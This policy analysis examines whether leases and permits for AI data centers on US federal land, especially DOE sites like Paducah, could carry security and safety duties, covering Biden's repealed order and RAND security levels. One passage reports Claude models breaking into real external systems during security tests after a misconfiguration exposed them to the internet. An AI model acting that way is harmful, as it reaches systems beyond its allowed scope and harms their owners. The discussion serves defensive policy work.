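# Federal Land and Faster Permits for AI Data Centers in the United States: Can Leases and Permits Carry Security and Safety Obligations?

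## What the federal government offers AI data centers

Since 2025 the United States government has offered companies federal land for artificial intelligence (AI) data centers and ordered agencies to speed up permits for them. Much of the land belongs to the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the national laboratories and the sites where the country once enriched uranium and made material for nuclear weapons.

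An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI models or run them for users. The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they draw, and the largest now draw about a gigawatt, or a billion watts. The standard example is OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it covers 875 acres, costs $32 billion, takes a few thousand construction workers about two years to build, and uses as much electricity as Seattle. In Epoch's newer ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus ranks first in November 2026, with roughly 1,037 megawatts for the computers alone. Cooling and other equipment add perhaps 20 to 40 percent at peak. Microsoft plans to reach about 2,263 megawatts at one Wisconsin campus in 2028. These figures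 are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Comparisons of data centers' power use with that of homes vary depending on whether they use a home's average or peak demand. The usual utility rule is that a gigawatt supplies about 750,000 homes, or 1.3 kilowatts each, averaged over the day. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, equates Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts with only 313,000 homes because he uses peak demand.

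Land is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a typical campus costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the remaining $14 billion covers the buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, labor and land. Low rent on a federal site is therefore a small benefit to a company, though being able to switch on its computers two years sooner might be a large one.

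### Why power and sites are scarce

Data centers used 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that they will use 11.8 percent by 2030. Its projections range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent, depending on how many AI chips companies install and how heavily they use them. In the central projection, data centers account for a third of the growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030.

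The grid is growing more slowly than data centers' demand for power. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reports an insurance broker's calculation that the power going to data centers has risen 19 percent a year since 2000, while grid capacity has risen 2 percent. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because data centers started from almost nothing. Waiting times are better evidence. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, found that companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, whereas the power plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to selling electricity. Utilities were also out of practice at building after some 25 years of nearly flat demand. A data center that is ready before the grid can fully supply it may wait years for full service, or accept a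 connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

A long list of proposed power plants doesn't help much either. The American Public Power Association's summary of Berkeley Lab's July 2026 figures lists 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage waiting to connect to the grid. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and 75 percent had been withdrawn. Gillett argues that the country has enough electricity for its data centers and that the problem is delivering it. If he is right, a site with high-capacity transmission lines is worth far more than one of the same size without them.

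Local consent has also become scarce. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and in all but one they backed restrictions or bans, according to Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Four Ohio towns banned any data center above 25 megawatts, a fortieth the size of a one-gigawatt campus. Companies plan to put about a quarter of the country's new AI infrastructure in Texas. In September, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental commission to stop issuing data center permits until the companies completed audits of their effects on the grid and on water, according to Bickerton (2026), *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. His elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections.

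Federal officials are using public land partly to get around this resistance, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

### The government as landlord and as regulator

The federal government deals with data centers in two capacities, and its power to set conditions is different in each.

As a landlord, the federal government can let companies use land it owns. DOE leases land under section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and a provision of the general federal property laws. No company has a right to the land, so DOE can choose its tenant, refuse everyone, or ask for any lawful terms that a tenant will accept. For data centers, the resulting contract is usually a ground lease, a long lease under which the tenant builds, owns and runs its own buildings while the government keeps the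 land. DOE can also grant an easement, a narrower right to use land for a stated purpose. The main limit on the government's terms is the developer's willingness to sign, since a developer that dislikes them can look for a private site in another state.

An agency acting as a regulator decides under a statute whether someone may do a particular thing. Its authority does not depend on the applicant's agreement or on who owns the land. But it can generally impose only conditions that the statute supports, and a court can strike down a condition that strays too far from the statute's purpose. The Texas commission, for example, can hold up a data center over air or water, but it would struggle to justify doing so over what an AI model inside might teach its users to do.

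A single project often involves both capacities, and different governments frequently hold them. Developers on federal land remain subject to state regulation. At DOE's site in Paducah, Kentucky, the federal government is the landlord, but the state's Public Service Commission must approve the agreement under which the data center gets its electricity.

President Trump used both capacities in his July 2025 order on permitting. He mainly instructed regulators to move faster, but he also told DOE and the Interior Department to make land available and empowered the Secretary of Defense to identify land on military bases, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury.

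### From the landowner to the AI company

Several companies usually stand between the Secretary of Energy, who leases the land, and an AI developer such as OpenAI. Each company contracts with the parties directly before and after it in this chain, so the developer usually doesn't sign the federal lease itself.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes how the roles are divided at Paducah. DOE owns the land. It selected Brookfield, an investment firm with large holdings in real estate and energy, as the site developer, the company that takes the land and builds the data center. Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus. NextEra Energy will build and own the power supply, which consists of 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. Two local cooperatives will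 sell the electricity, Big Rivers at wholesale and Jackson Purchase at retail. Private investment in the whole project comes to more than $100 billion.

The announcement does not name an AI company that would train or run models in the buildings. That company would come in later as the developer's customer or tenant, and DOE would not need a contract with it. Some AI companies have their own data centers. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has two near Memphis. When the developer and the user are different companies, outsiders may never learn who the user is. According to Epoch AI, researchers often do not know for sure whose work a data center's computers are doing, even after it opens.

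The government, as landlord, might well want a lease to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. But a developer that trains no models has no weights to guard, so a promise from the developer alone would not protect the AI company's weights. The duty would also have to bind the AI company, normally through a flow-down clause, which obliges a leaseholder to impose the same duty on its tenants and contractors.

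### Sixteen sites, then four

The Department of Energy (DOE) began by asking the industry what it wanted. On April 3, 2025, the department's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country for Data Center* (2025) advertised sites with energy infrastructure already in place, research laboratories next door, and a chance of fast permits for new power plants, including nuclear ones. The formal document, *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), followed four days later and set a target of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operations by the end of 2027.

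The request for information was not binding on anyone. DOE was not taking bids, and it reserved the right to offer all, some or none of the sites. The list included eleven national laboratories, two closed uranium enrichment plants (Paducah, and Portsmouth in Ohio) and three sites of the nuclear weapons complex. The space at these sites varied widely. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico identified two plots of about nine acres each, while the Savannah River Site in South Carolina covers 310 square miles. The table lists selected sites with details from the request.

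| Site | Land | Power and water | Chosen in July 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | 3,556 acres | Up to 3 gigawatts; 30 million gallons of water a day | Yes |
| Idaho National Laboratory | 890 square miles, about 62,000 acres of it DOE's own | Four working reactors; a new transmission line due in 2028 | Yes |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 562 acres, about 100 suited to early building | 500-kilovolt lines; gas pipeline nearby | Yes |
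| Savannah River, South Carolina | 310 square miles | No figures | Yes |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 3,475 acres, 1,200 of them under the old plant | 2.2 gigawatts; 40 million gallons of water a day | No |
| Argonne, Illinois | 110 acres | Room for a 1-gigawatt data park; 345-kilovolt line within a mile | No |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | About 40 acres | 100 megawatts at most without new sources | No |
| Kansas City, Missouri | 50 acres | Residential supply only | No |

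The department also outlined possible lease terms. The developer might bear all the costs and liabilities of construction and operation, including any grid upgrades, and DOE might count in-kind contributions toward those costs. The developer would have to comply with state and local electricity rules.

On July 24, 2025, the Department of Energy announced that it had chosen Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, Paducah and Savannah River as sites for AI data centers and energy infrastructure (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). It gave one general reason for all four, that they suited large data centers and new power generation. The department said it could pick partners by the end of the year, and it left open the possibility of choosing other sites.

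The four sites have since progressed differently. By July 2026, DOE had a developer for Paducah and was about to negotiate a lease at Savannah River. In August, however, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was not accepting the proposals it had solicited for Oak Ridge. Portsmouth, which was not on the July 2025 list, now has a project with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio that includes 10 gigawatts of new generation. DOE expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, later than originally planned.

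### What comes with an old nuclear site

Paducah and Portsmouth enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, a now-obsolete method that used enormous amounts of electricity. Both sites were therefore built to receive gigawatts of power, which is what data center developers most lack in a site. Both also have river water, rail lines and thousands of acres under a single owner, and the Department of Energy (DOE) says Paducah has fiber-optic connections as well. In Idaho, DOE has already done much of the geological study and permitting work for new reactors, which a developer hoping for nuclear power would otherwise have to start from scratch.

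In its request, the department also listed "secure locations" among the advantages of its land. Some of the sites have fences, controlled gates and patrols, and Sandia is on an Air Force base. These measures provide some physical protection, but they don't stop intruders who come in over the network. Epoch AI points out that even physical secrecy is difficult at this scale, because thousands of workers from many firms pass through during construction and anyone with satellite images can spot the cooling equipment.

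The land comes with heavy burdens. DOE projects that cleanup at Paducah will run until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Workers have to demolish buildings, take apart the uranium converters, remove refrigerant and treat a large plume of contaminated groundwater, for decades beside a working data center. Savannah River requires a permit for any activity on any tract, and the conditions can include keeping access to monitoring stations open, leaving buffers around wetlands or relocating endangered species. At Paducah, a citizens' advisory board and a local redevelopment body must be consulted. A tenant on such land therefore has a landlord with continuing duties of its own on the property, and faces more visits and rules than a private owner would impose.

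### What the government asks for in return

The Department of Energy (DOE) has published some of what it wants from these projects. *Powering America's AI Future* lists the terms of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, President Trump's framework for data centers and electricity bills. The terms all concern electricity, money and jobs. Technology companies are to supply or buy new power for their own needs, pay for the grid upgrades they cause, negotiate separate electricity rates, invest in local jobs and coordinate with grid operators.

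In its 2025 request, DOE asked little about AI itself. Its questions fell into ten categories and covered topics such as cooling, taxes, tribal rights and which DOE data would help train new models. DOE listed physical security and cybersecurity as possible challenges of building on its sites, but it did not ask how a tenant would protect model weights or whether anyone would test the models for dangerous abilities.

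Those two omissions correspond to two kinds of duty. A security obligation is a duty to protect the facility, its chips, its networks or its model weights from theft, sabotage or intrusion. A safety obligation concerns what the AI models can do, and might require a company to test them for dangerous abilities or report incidents. President Biden set a precedent for writing such duties into leases in January 2025, when he issued an order attaching AI conditions to federal sites. President Trump later repealed it. If a company trains or runs AI on public land, does the public, as the landowner, get a say in how well the company guards its models and how carefully it tests them?

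## The January 2025 order that put AI conditions in leases, and its repeal

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It directed DOE and the Department of Defense to lease land for AI data centers and to write duties concerning AI into the leases. President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, the day before DOE announced its sites, so no DOE lease ever contained those duties. The order is still worth reading closely because it shows how such duties look in legal language and where the drafters left gaps.

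Biden's order imposed these duties as lease terms, so they applied only to companies that chose to lease federal land for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one able to train a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best of its day. They did not apply to a company that trained the same model on private land.

### The timetable

Biden gave each department until February 28, 2025, to identify at least three suitable sites, "if possible". The departments then had until March 31 to invite bids, 30 days to receive them, and until June 30 to announce winners. Agencies were to aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025. The leases would set targets of starting construction by January 1, 2026, and running at full capacity by December 31, 2027.

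Besides its building plans, each bidder had to describe the AI training it expected at the site and the security measures it proposed, including who could enter and what they could reach, unless the two Secretaries thought this unnecessary. DOE would therefore have known something about the AI work before it picked a winner. At Paducah, by contrast, it announced a developer without naming any AI company.

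The departments' deadline for drawing up the lease framework was also June 30, so companies could have competed for sites before seeing the terms. The Commerce Department, which was to choose the security standards, had no separate deadline. Bidders trying to estimate the cost of compliance would have had to guess.

Axios' *White House unveils AI data center executive order* (2025) noted on the day of signing that much of the order depended on studies and agency actions due after Trump took office.

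### What a leaseholder would have owed

The table lists the main duties. Where the last column lists no agency, DOE or the Defense Department, as landlord, would have been responsible by default for checking compliance.

| Duty | Operative words | Who had to comply | Who would set terms or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | "adherence to technical standards and guidelines for cyber, supply-chain, and physical security" | No party named; in practice the leaseholder | Commerce picks the standards; no inspector named |
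| Model evaluation | "collaborative research and evaluations on AI models" | Owners and operators of frontier data centers | The AI Safety Institute, under a signed memorandum |
| National-security assessment | "regularly recurring assessments" | Owners and operators of AI data centers | "the Federal Government" |
| Investors | "report information about investments or financial capital" | Companies with a federal contract | The Secretaries of Defense and Energy, who could have investors' roles limited |
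| US-made chips | "an appropriate share" | AI developers that own and operate their data center | Defense or Energy, consulting Commerce |
| Clean power | "sufficient new clean power generation resources" | Companies building, owning or operating the project | None named |
| Costs | "bear all responsibility for paying any costs" | Companies with a federal contract | None named |
| Spare computing for small firms | "develop plans to make available computational resources" | Owners and operators of frontier data centers | None named |
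| Labor | "plans to use high labor standards" | Bidders | Defense and Energy, when choosing winners |

The security duty covered any buildings, equipment, data and model weights that companies created, obtained, changed, used or kept on the land or while working there. On one reading, weights that a company trained on federal land would have stayed under the duty after the company copied them to a data center elsewhere, though the text is unclear on this. Commerce was to select the standards from those already available, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the two departments leasing out the land. It would do this through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, a unit set up to study and test advanced models.

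Biden also told the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations within a year on protecting the computing hardware at military sites, and told DOE to impose essentially the same rules where the law allowed. These regulations were the only part of the leasing program for which he specified penalties.

Model evaluation was the order's clearest safety obligation, because the AI Safety Institute would have looked for "national-security or other significant risks" and not only for weak defenses against theft. Owners and operators also had to help the government assess the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites and, where procurement law allowed, commit to giving it access to those models for national-security uses. But the order mostly required them to cooperate. Biden did not specify how often the institute would test a model or whether it would do so before release,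 and he did not give it the power to hold back a model that did badly.

The order left a larger gap around the companies that train the models. Most of its duties fell on "non-Federal parties", which it defined as private companies that contract with DOE or the Defense Department. It also let the owner of a data center differ from its operator. An AI company that only rented computers from a site developer might therefore have had no federal contract and no direct duty to let anyone evaluate its models. The developer would have promised cooperation over models it did not own. A flow-down clause, requiring the developer to pass its duties on to its tenants, could have closed this gap, but the order didn't include one. The chip rule was even narrower, because it applied to "AI developers owning and operating" their data centers. It might not have applied to anyone at a site like Paducah, where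 an investment firm develops and operates the campus.

The departments had wide discretion to weaken these terms, because they had to include them only to the extent consistent with their legal authority and with national defense, national security or the public interest.

The duties unrelated to AI were often stricter. Companies had to obtain new clean power that matched the data center's electricity use hour by hour and could physically reach it, so buying credits from a distant solar farm would not have been enough. Nuclear and geothermal plants counted as clean, as did gas plants that captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. Companies also had to pay fair market value for the land and cover the costs of environmental reviews, transmission lines and eventual decommissioning. A developer could meet the chip requirement by buying a share of its most advanced processors from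 American factories or by producing a plan to qualify such chips for later use.

The White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) listed prevailing wages and high labor standards among developers' "contractual obligations," but the order made them criteria for choosing among bids. Promises on pay would have bound the winning bidder only if the department then wrote them into the lease.

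### Six months in force

Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, issued in October 2023, on his first day in office. He did not repeal the data center order in his first week, according to GovCIO Media's *Trump Rescinds Biden AI EO, Shifts Development to Private Sector*. He liked that order's central idea and told reporters, "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers" (Shivaram, 2025, *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*).

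The Department of Energy (DOE) then carried out the early steps in altered form. It advertised its sixteen sites in April, about five weeks after Biden's deadline for finding three, and kept almost the same target dates for construction and operation. But it cited Trump's order of January 23, 2025, on removing barriers to AI leadership, as the policy behind its request, and it asked only for information, whereas Biden had called for bids. DOE had not selected a winner by June 30, and it did not invite applications for the Idaho land until September 8, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*.

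Trump repealed Biden's order in one sentence, section 4 of his July order on permitting (Federal Register, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). He didn't need a vote in Congress because Biden's order was not a statute. Signed leases would have been harder to undo, because revoking an executive order does not by itself cancel a contract.

The administration justified the repeal in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) by saying the old order "would have saddled" data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The complaint about climate is accurate, as the clean-power clause shows. The complaint about DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion programs) is hard to match to the order's text, where the word "diversity" occurs once, in a passage on the geology of geothermal zones. The administration may have had in mind the labor criteria,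 which refer to an earlier Biden order on job quality, or the order's attention to local communities. The repeal also ended the duties to protect model weights and evaluate models, and the fact sheet gives no reason for ending them.

### What survived

Biden's rule on costs survived with the least change. The cost terms in DOE's April request closely follow the January order's wording, down to the sums owed to transmission companies. The plan to share spare computing was reduced to a question about whether companies might offer computing credits to DOE or university researchers. By September, applicants for the Idaho site could choose whether to raise the idea.

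DOE dropped the clean power requirement early. In *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, an April 2025 Just Security podcast, Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, singled this out as the notable change in DOE's request. He thought that opening the sites to every kind of energy would give developers more options, and the gas plants now planned for Paducah support his view.

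None of the AI duties reappeared in DOE's request or in Trump's July order. The closest language in the July order makes leases on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations", which would normally mean protecting the base and its personnel. A June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity again addressed advanced AI models, but did not link them to land. Companies take part under it voluntarily, and Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the order expressly authorizes no mandatory license or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model.

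### The case for conditions

Biden presented the leases as an exchange. Companies would get sites near large transmission lines, priority for their permits and DOE's help with the grid. In return, the government would "hold AI developers accountable" through contractual duties. His White House said AI was "too important to be offshored" and that building it at home would help keep powerful systems away from adversaries. Will LaRivee of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, urged Trump to keep the order for similar reasons, although he accepted that the new administration might reduce its focus on AI safety and clean energy.

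Biden's order already charged developers fair market value for federal land, so the AI duties are easier to defend as a condition of faster development than as compensation for the land. Ben Della Rocca, who led the drafting at the National Security Council, explained in *Energy*, a ChinaTalk interview, that the main attraction of federal sites was avoiding many of the state and local land-use approvals that delay data centers. A private landowner can't offer that advantage. How much the government can ask in return depends on how much this advantage is worth to developers.

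The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors faster building, made a stronger argument for security duties. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* argues that American AI companies are racing one another, so a company that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers may fall behind rivals that don't. The public bears much of the harm if a powerful model is stolen, yet each company has reason to spend too little on preventing theft. IFP therefore wanted the government to tie help with energy and permits to security requirements, in zones holding clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A shorter version, rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, calls for "nation-state-grade" investment in security.

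This argument explains why companies might not protect their models well enough if left alone, but it is less convincing as a defense of Biden's method. A company that found the security terms too costly could train on private land, where it would have the same incentive to underspend and its model would be just as valuable to a thief. Lease conditions would then protect only the models of companies already willing to pay for security, unless the federal offer was good enough to attract the others. IFP's proposal answers this objection better than Biden's order did, because it offered help with financing and supply chains as well as land. Biden's order also called for existing standards and did not guarantee that these would stop a foreign intelligence service.

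Supporters of conditions don't all want the same ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* for binding duties to protect ratepayers and the climate. Its proposal would bar data centers on federal land from using oil, gas or nuclear power. That would rule out the current plan for Paducah and remove much of Idaho's appeal as a site for new reactors.

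### The case against conditions

The Trump administration's main argument was about speed. Its AI Action Plan, released the day of the repeal, said environmental permitting and other regulations made it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure quickly enough, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025). C3 News Mag argued that, as a general principle for DOE's land, "other priorities should be subsidiary to speed-to-power." Its article borrowed the idea of Special Compute Zones but proposed rewarding developers for reaching power-generation milestones.

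This argument is strong against the clean-power rule. Tim Fist of IFP said in the ChinaTalk interview that companies could not deploy gas with carbon capture in the time available. Della Rocca himself doubted that nuclear power would help much in the late 2020s. He was more excited about geothermal energy, but conventional geothermal resources are mainly in the western states, and three of the four sites that DOE chose are in the East. Newer methods could widen the choice of sites, but Arnab Datta, also of IFP, estimated that three wells yield about 10 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt campus would need about 300 wells. A developer could hardly have met both Biden's power rule and his 2027 deadline at most of these sites.

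The critics' best evidence of delay concerns energy. It doesn't apply to model evaluation, because a company can sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute without building a new power plant. The security terms might have caused some delay, since strong physical security can affect a building's design and vetting workers takes time. Fist objected to the clean-power rule and to the environmental review that building on federal land triggers, while his own institute was asking for security conditions. The government could have dropped the energy duties and kept the AI duties.

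Events since the repeal also suggest that Biden's conditions were not the main obstacle. DOE dropped the conditions but kept the target dates, and still missed them. At Savannah River, DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration did not choose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease until July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). That was more than six months after Biden's target for breaking ground. Oak Ridge has stalled, and Paducah is also running late. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists other causes of delay that the repeal did not remove, including state and federal rules on both the data center and its power source. *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* (Bazilian and Owens, 2026) likewise concludes that a federal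 site removes one bottleneck but leaves environmental review, power, grid connection and financing to be solved. This evidence suggests that the AI duties would have been a small part of the delay, though it does not prove that the projects would have moved as fast with Biden's conditions attached.

Other critics worried about who could afford to comply. Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* warned that the strict criteria for bidders might favor large technology companies and that the added burdens "could deter private-sector investment altogether". The drafters had expected the first objection, so they told the departments to choose at least one bid from a consortium of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified one applied, and to weigh whether a bidder already had a federal site. These measures were modest, and the duty to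 share spare computing required only a plan. But the cost of a campus favors rich companies far more than any security standard does, and after the repeal DOE's partner at Paducah was still a large firm, Brookfield.

The worry about deterring investment is harder to dismiss. Biden pushed for the order partly because technology companies were considering subsidized sites in the Middle East, according to Scientific American's *Biden Opens Publicly Owned Land to Data Centers Run on Clean Energy*. Each new duty made the American sites a little less attractive, which worked against the order if its aim was to keep data centers in the United States.

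The industry's public statements don't show how much the duties would have mattered. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for internet and network companies, commended Biden's plan and its attention to energy and data infrastructure on the day he signed it. Six months later, in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Anthropic said it was "encouraged" by the new plan's focus on accelerating infrastructure and federal adoption of AI. Companies welcomed land and power from both presidents, but neither statement is good evidence of what INCOMPAS or Anthropic would have accepted in a lease.

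The Trump administration still attaches demanding conditions to federal land when it wants something in return. In November 2026 the Army opened land at nine bases to data center developers. The developers must supply their own power and be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*.

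## Which security and safety obligations a site lease could carry

An Army officer can check a developer's promise of 14 days of backup power by inspecting the generators and fuel tanks, because they are on Army land. A landlord could check some AI obligations the same way, such as requirements for guards and locked server halls. But an AI company can copy model weights to another state within hours, and it may decide at a distant office whether a model is safe to release.

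It therefore matters whether a duty applies to the site, the model, or access to them. Site duties cover guards, entry, staff, networks, chips and hardware suppliers. Model duties cover protecting the weights, testing the model and reporting incidents. Access duties require the tenant to let government inspectors into the building or let evaluators use the model. Without access duties, the landlord has to rely on the tenant's own statements that it is meeting its other duties.

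### How much security to ask for

A clause requiring "adequate security" would let the tenant decide what was adequate. The usual measure is a five-level scale that RAND (2024), a research organization, proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND defined each level by the attackers a company could expect to stop. A company at Security Level 1 (SL1) can stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can also stop professionals looking for an easy target. The table covers the higher levels, each of which includes all the security measures from the levels below it.

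| Level | Attackers | Measures on the site | Measures on the weights | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees | Guards or locks at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | A few central copies, which staff can use only through restricted software | 2 |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | More guards; a log of every entry; no personal devices near the weights | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
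| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters | Storage on a network with no outside connection | 8 |

RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. A 2024 lease that simply required "SL5" would have set a goal that no inspector could have confirmed was met.

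Several groups have since tried to turn the scale into something closer to a building code. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies and data center operators. The draft supplements NIST SP 800-53, the government's general catalog of security controls. RAND had considered only the theft of weights, but the draft also covers sabotage and stolen research. It includes only measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as construction and chip design. The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

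RAND has also been working on a standard for SL3. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July included that standard, the SL5 draft and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. That month NIST also issued its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. A landlord would find most of those easier to inspect than the computers.

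General security standards already exist, but *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), concludes that the most widely used ones were not designed for AI training. A lease could require the general standards now and NIST's AI standard once it is finished. However, some security features have to be built in during construction, which makes waiting for the NIST standard a problem. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that adding security features to a finished data center is harder and more expensive than designing them in.

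### What each duty involves

The next table sets out how DOE, as landlord, might check each duty and what could go wrong.

| Duty | How DOE could check | Main cost to the tenant | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and entry control | Visit unannounced; send testers to try to get in | Wages and special construction | An employee with a valid badge steals the data |
| Staff vetting | Audit the files or run the checks itself | Slower hiring; fewer foreign staff | A vetted employee takes a bribe |
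| Network isolation | Trace the cables; probe for hidden links | Lost customers and slower work | A wrong setting reconnects the network |
| Chip inventory | Match serial numbers to purchase records | Staff time | Every chip is present, but DOE can't tell what it is running |
| Hardware supply chain | Open and test sample devices | Fewer suppliers and longer waits | Tampering is too subtle for the test |
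| Protection of weights | Stage a theft; read the access logs | Slower research | A thief finds a weaker copy elsewhere |
| Testing before use or release | Ask the evaluator for a dated report | Staff time; perhaps a later release | The test misses an ability, or the company ignores the result |
| Incident reporting | Compare reports with system logs | Embarrassment and legal risk | The company misses the incident or calls it minor |
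| Access for inspectors and evaluators | Use the right regularly | Escorts and exposure of trade secrets | Inspectors see the building but not the model |

### Duties on the place

For the building, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure, with shielding to keep anyone outside from picking up the equipment's radio signals. Windows are banned unless a safety code requires them. People enter through two interlocking doors, and at least two fully vetted people must be present at all times. A DOE inspector could check most of this by walking through the building. But the draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the rooms, so a landlord that wanted an outside certifier would have to name one in the lease.

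No public price exists for building a gigawatt campus this way, but a rough estimate is possible. Epoch AI estimates that a typical gigawatt of data center capacity costs $44 billion, of which $14 billion goes to things other than computing hardware. If secure construction added 10 percent to that $14 billion, the extra cost would be $1.4 billion, or about 3 percent of the total. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt data center more than $500 million over its life. If that loss grows in proportion to size, a gigawatt campus would lose $1.4 billion from about three months' delay. A developer that knows the rules before it hires an architect may lose little time, but changing the rules halfway through construction could be ruinous.

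Vetting is harder because the government does it slowly and companies can't do it as thoroughly. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers, with interviews of employees and their references for the top two, but Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting can ever be good enough. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that AI companies depend heavily on staff who aren't US citizens. The government could help with vetting as well as require it. IFP proposes that the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies help screen people who would handle sensitive hardware or data.

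A background check at the gate would still miss many of the leading engineers, because they work remotely. Thiergart observed that getting them to "move to the desert" to work beside their computers would be extremely hard. The SL5 draft allows remote work, but only from offices that meet the same physical rules as the data center. A lease that applied this standard to a campus in Kentucky would therefore also have to cover the engineers' offices elsewhere, such as a shielded room in San Francisco.

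Network isolation offers stronger protection than fences, but a company that sells access to its models over the internet can hardly disconnect from it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings that run trained models and connect to the outside through one-way data links. Companies could build them with proven technology, a considerable advance on what RAND thought possible two years earlier. But their users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A landlord could reasonably ask for one such building on a large campus, but it would probably lose the tenant if it asked for the whole campus to work this way.

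Isolation also has to work in practice. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real external systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Better guards and more careful hiring checks would not have prevented the break-ins, but an independent check of the isolation before each dangerous test might have, and a lease could require one.

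For hardware, a tenant could keep a register of every chip, and DOE could count the chips. A better method is attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to prove its identity and what software it started with. An inspector could then verify the chip remotely without trusting the tenant's other computers. Thiergart and colleagues find that today's chips fall short of what SL5 requires. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and chipmakers generally don't promise protection against someone who can physically attack the device. A site developer can't fix these shortcomings by signing a lease, and FAI adds that AI hardware has so few suppliers that even large buyers have little bargaining power.

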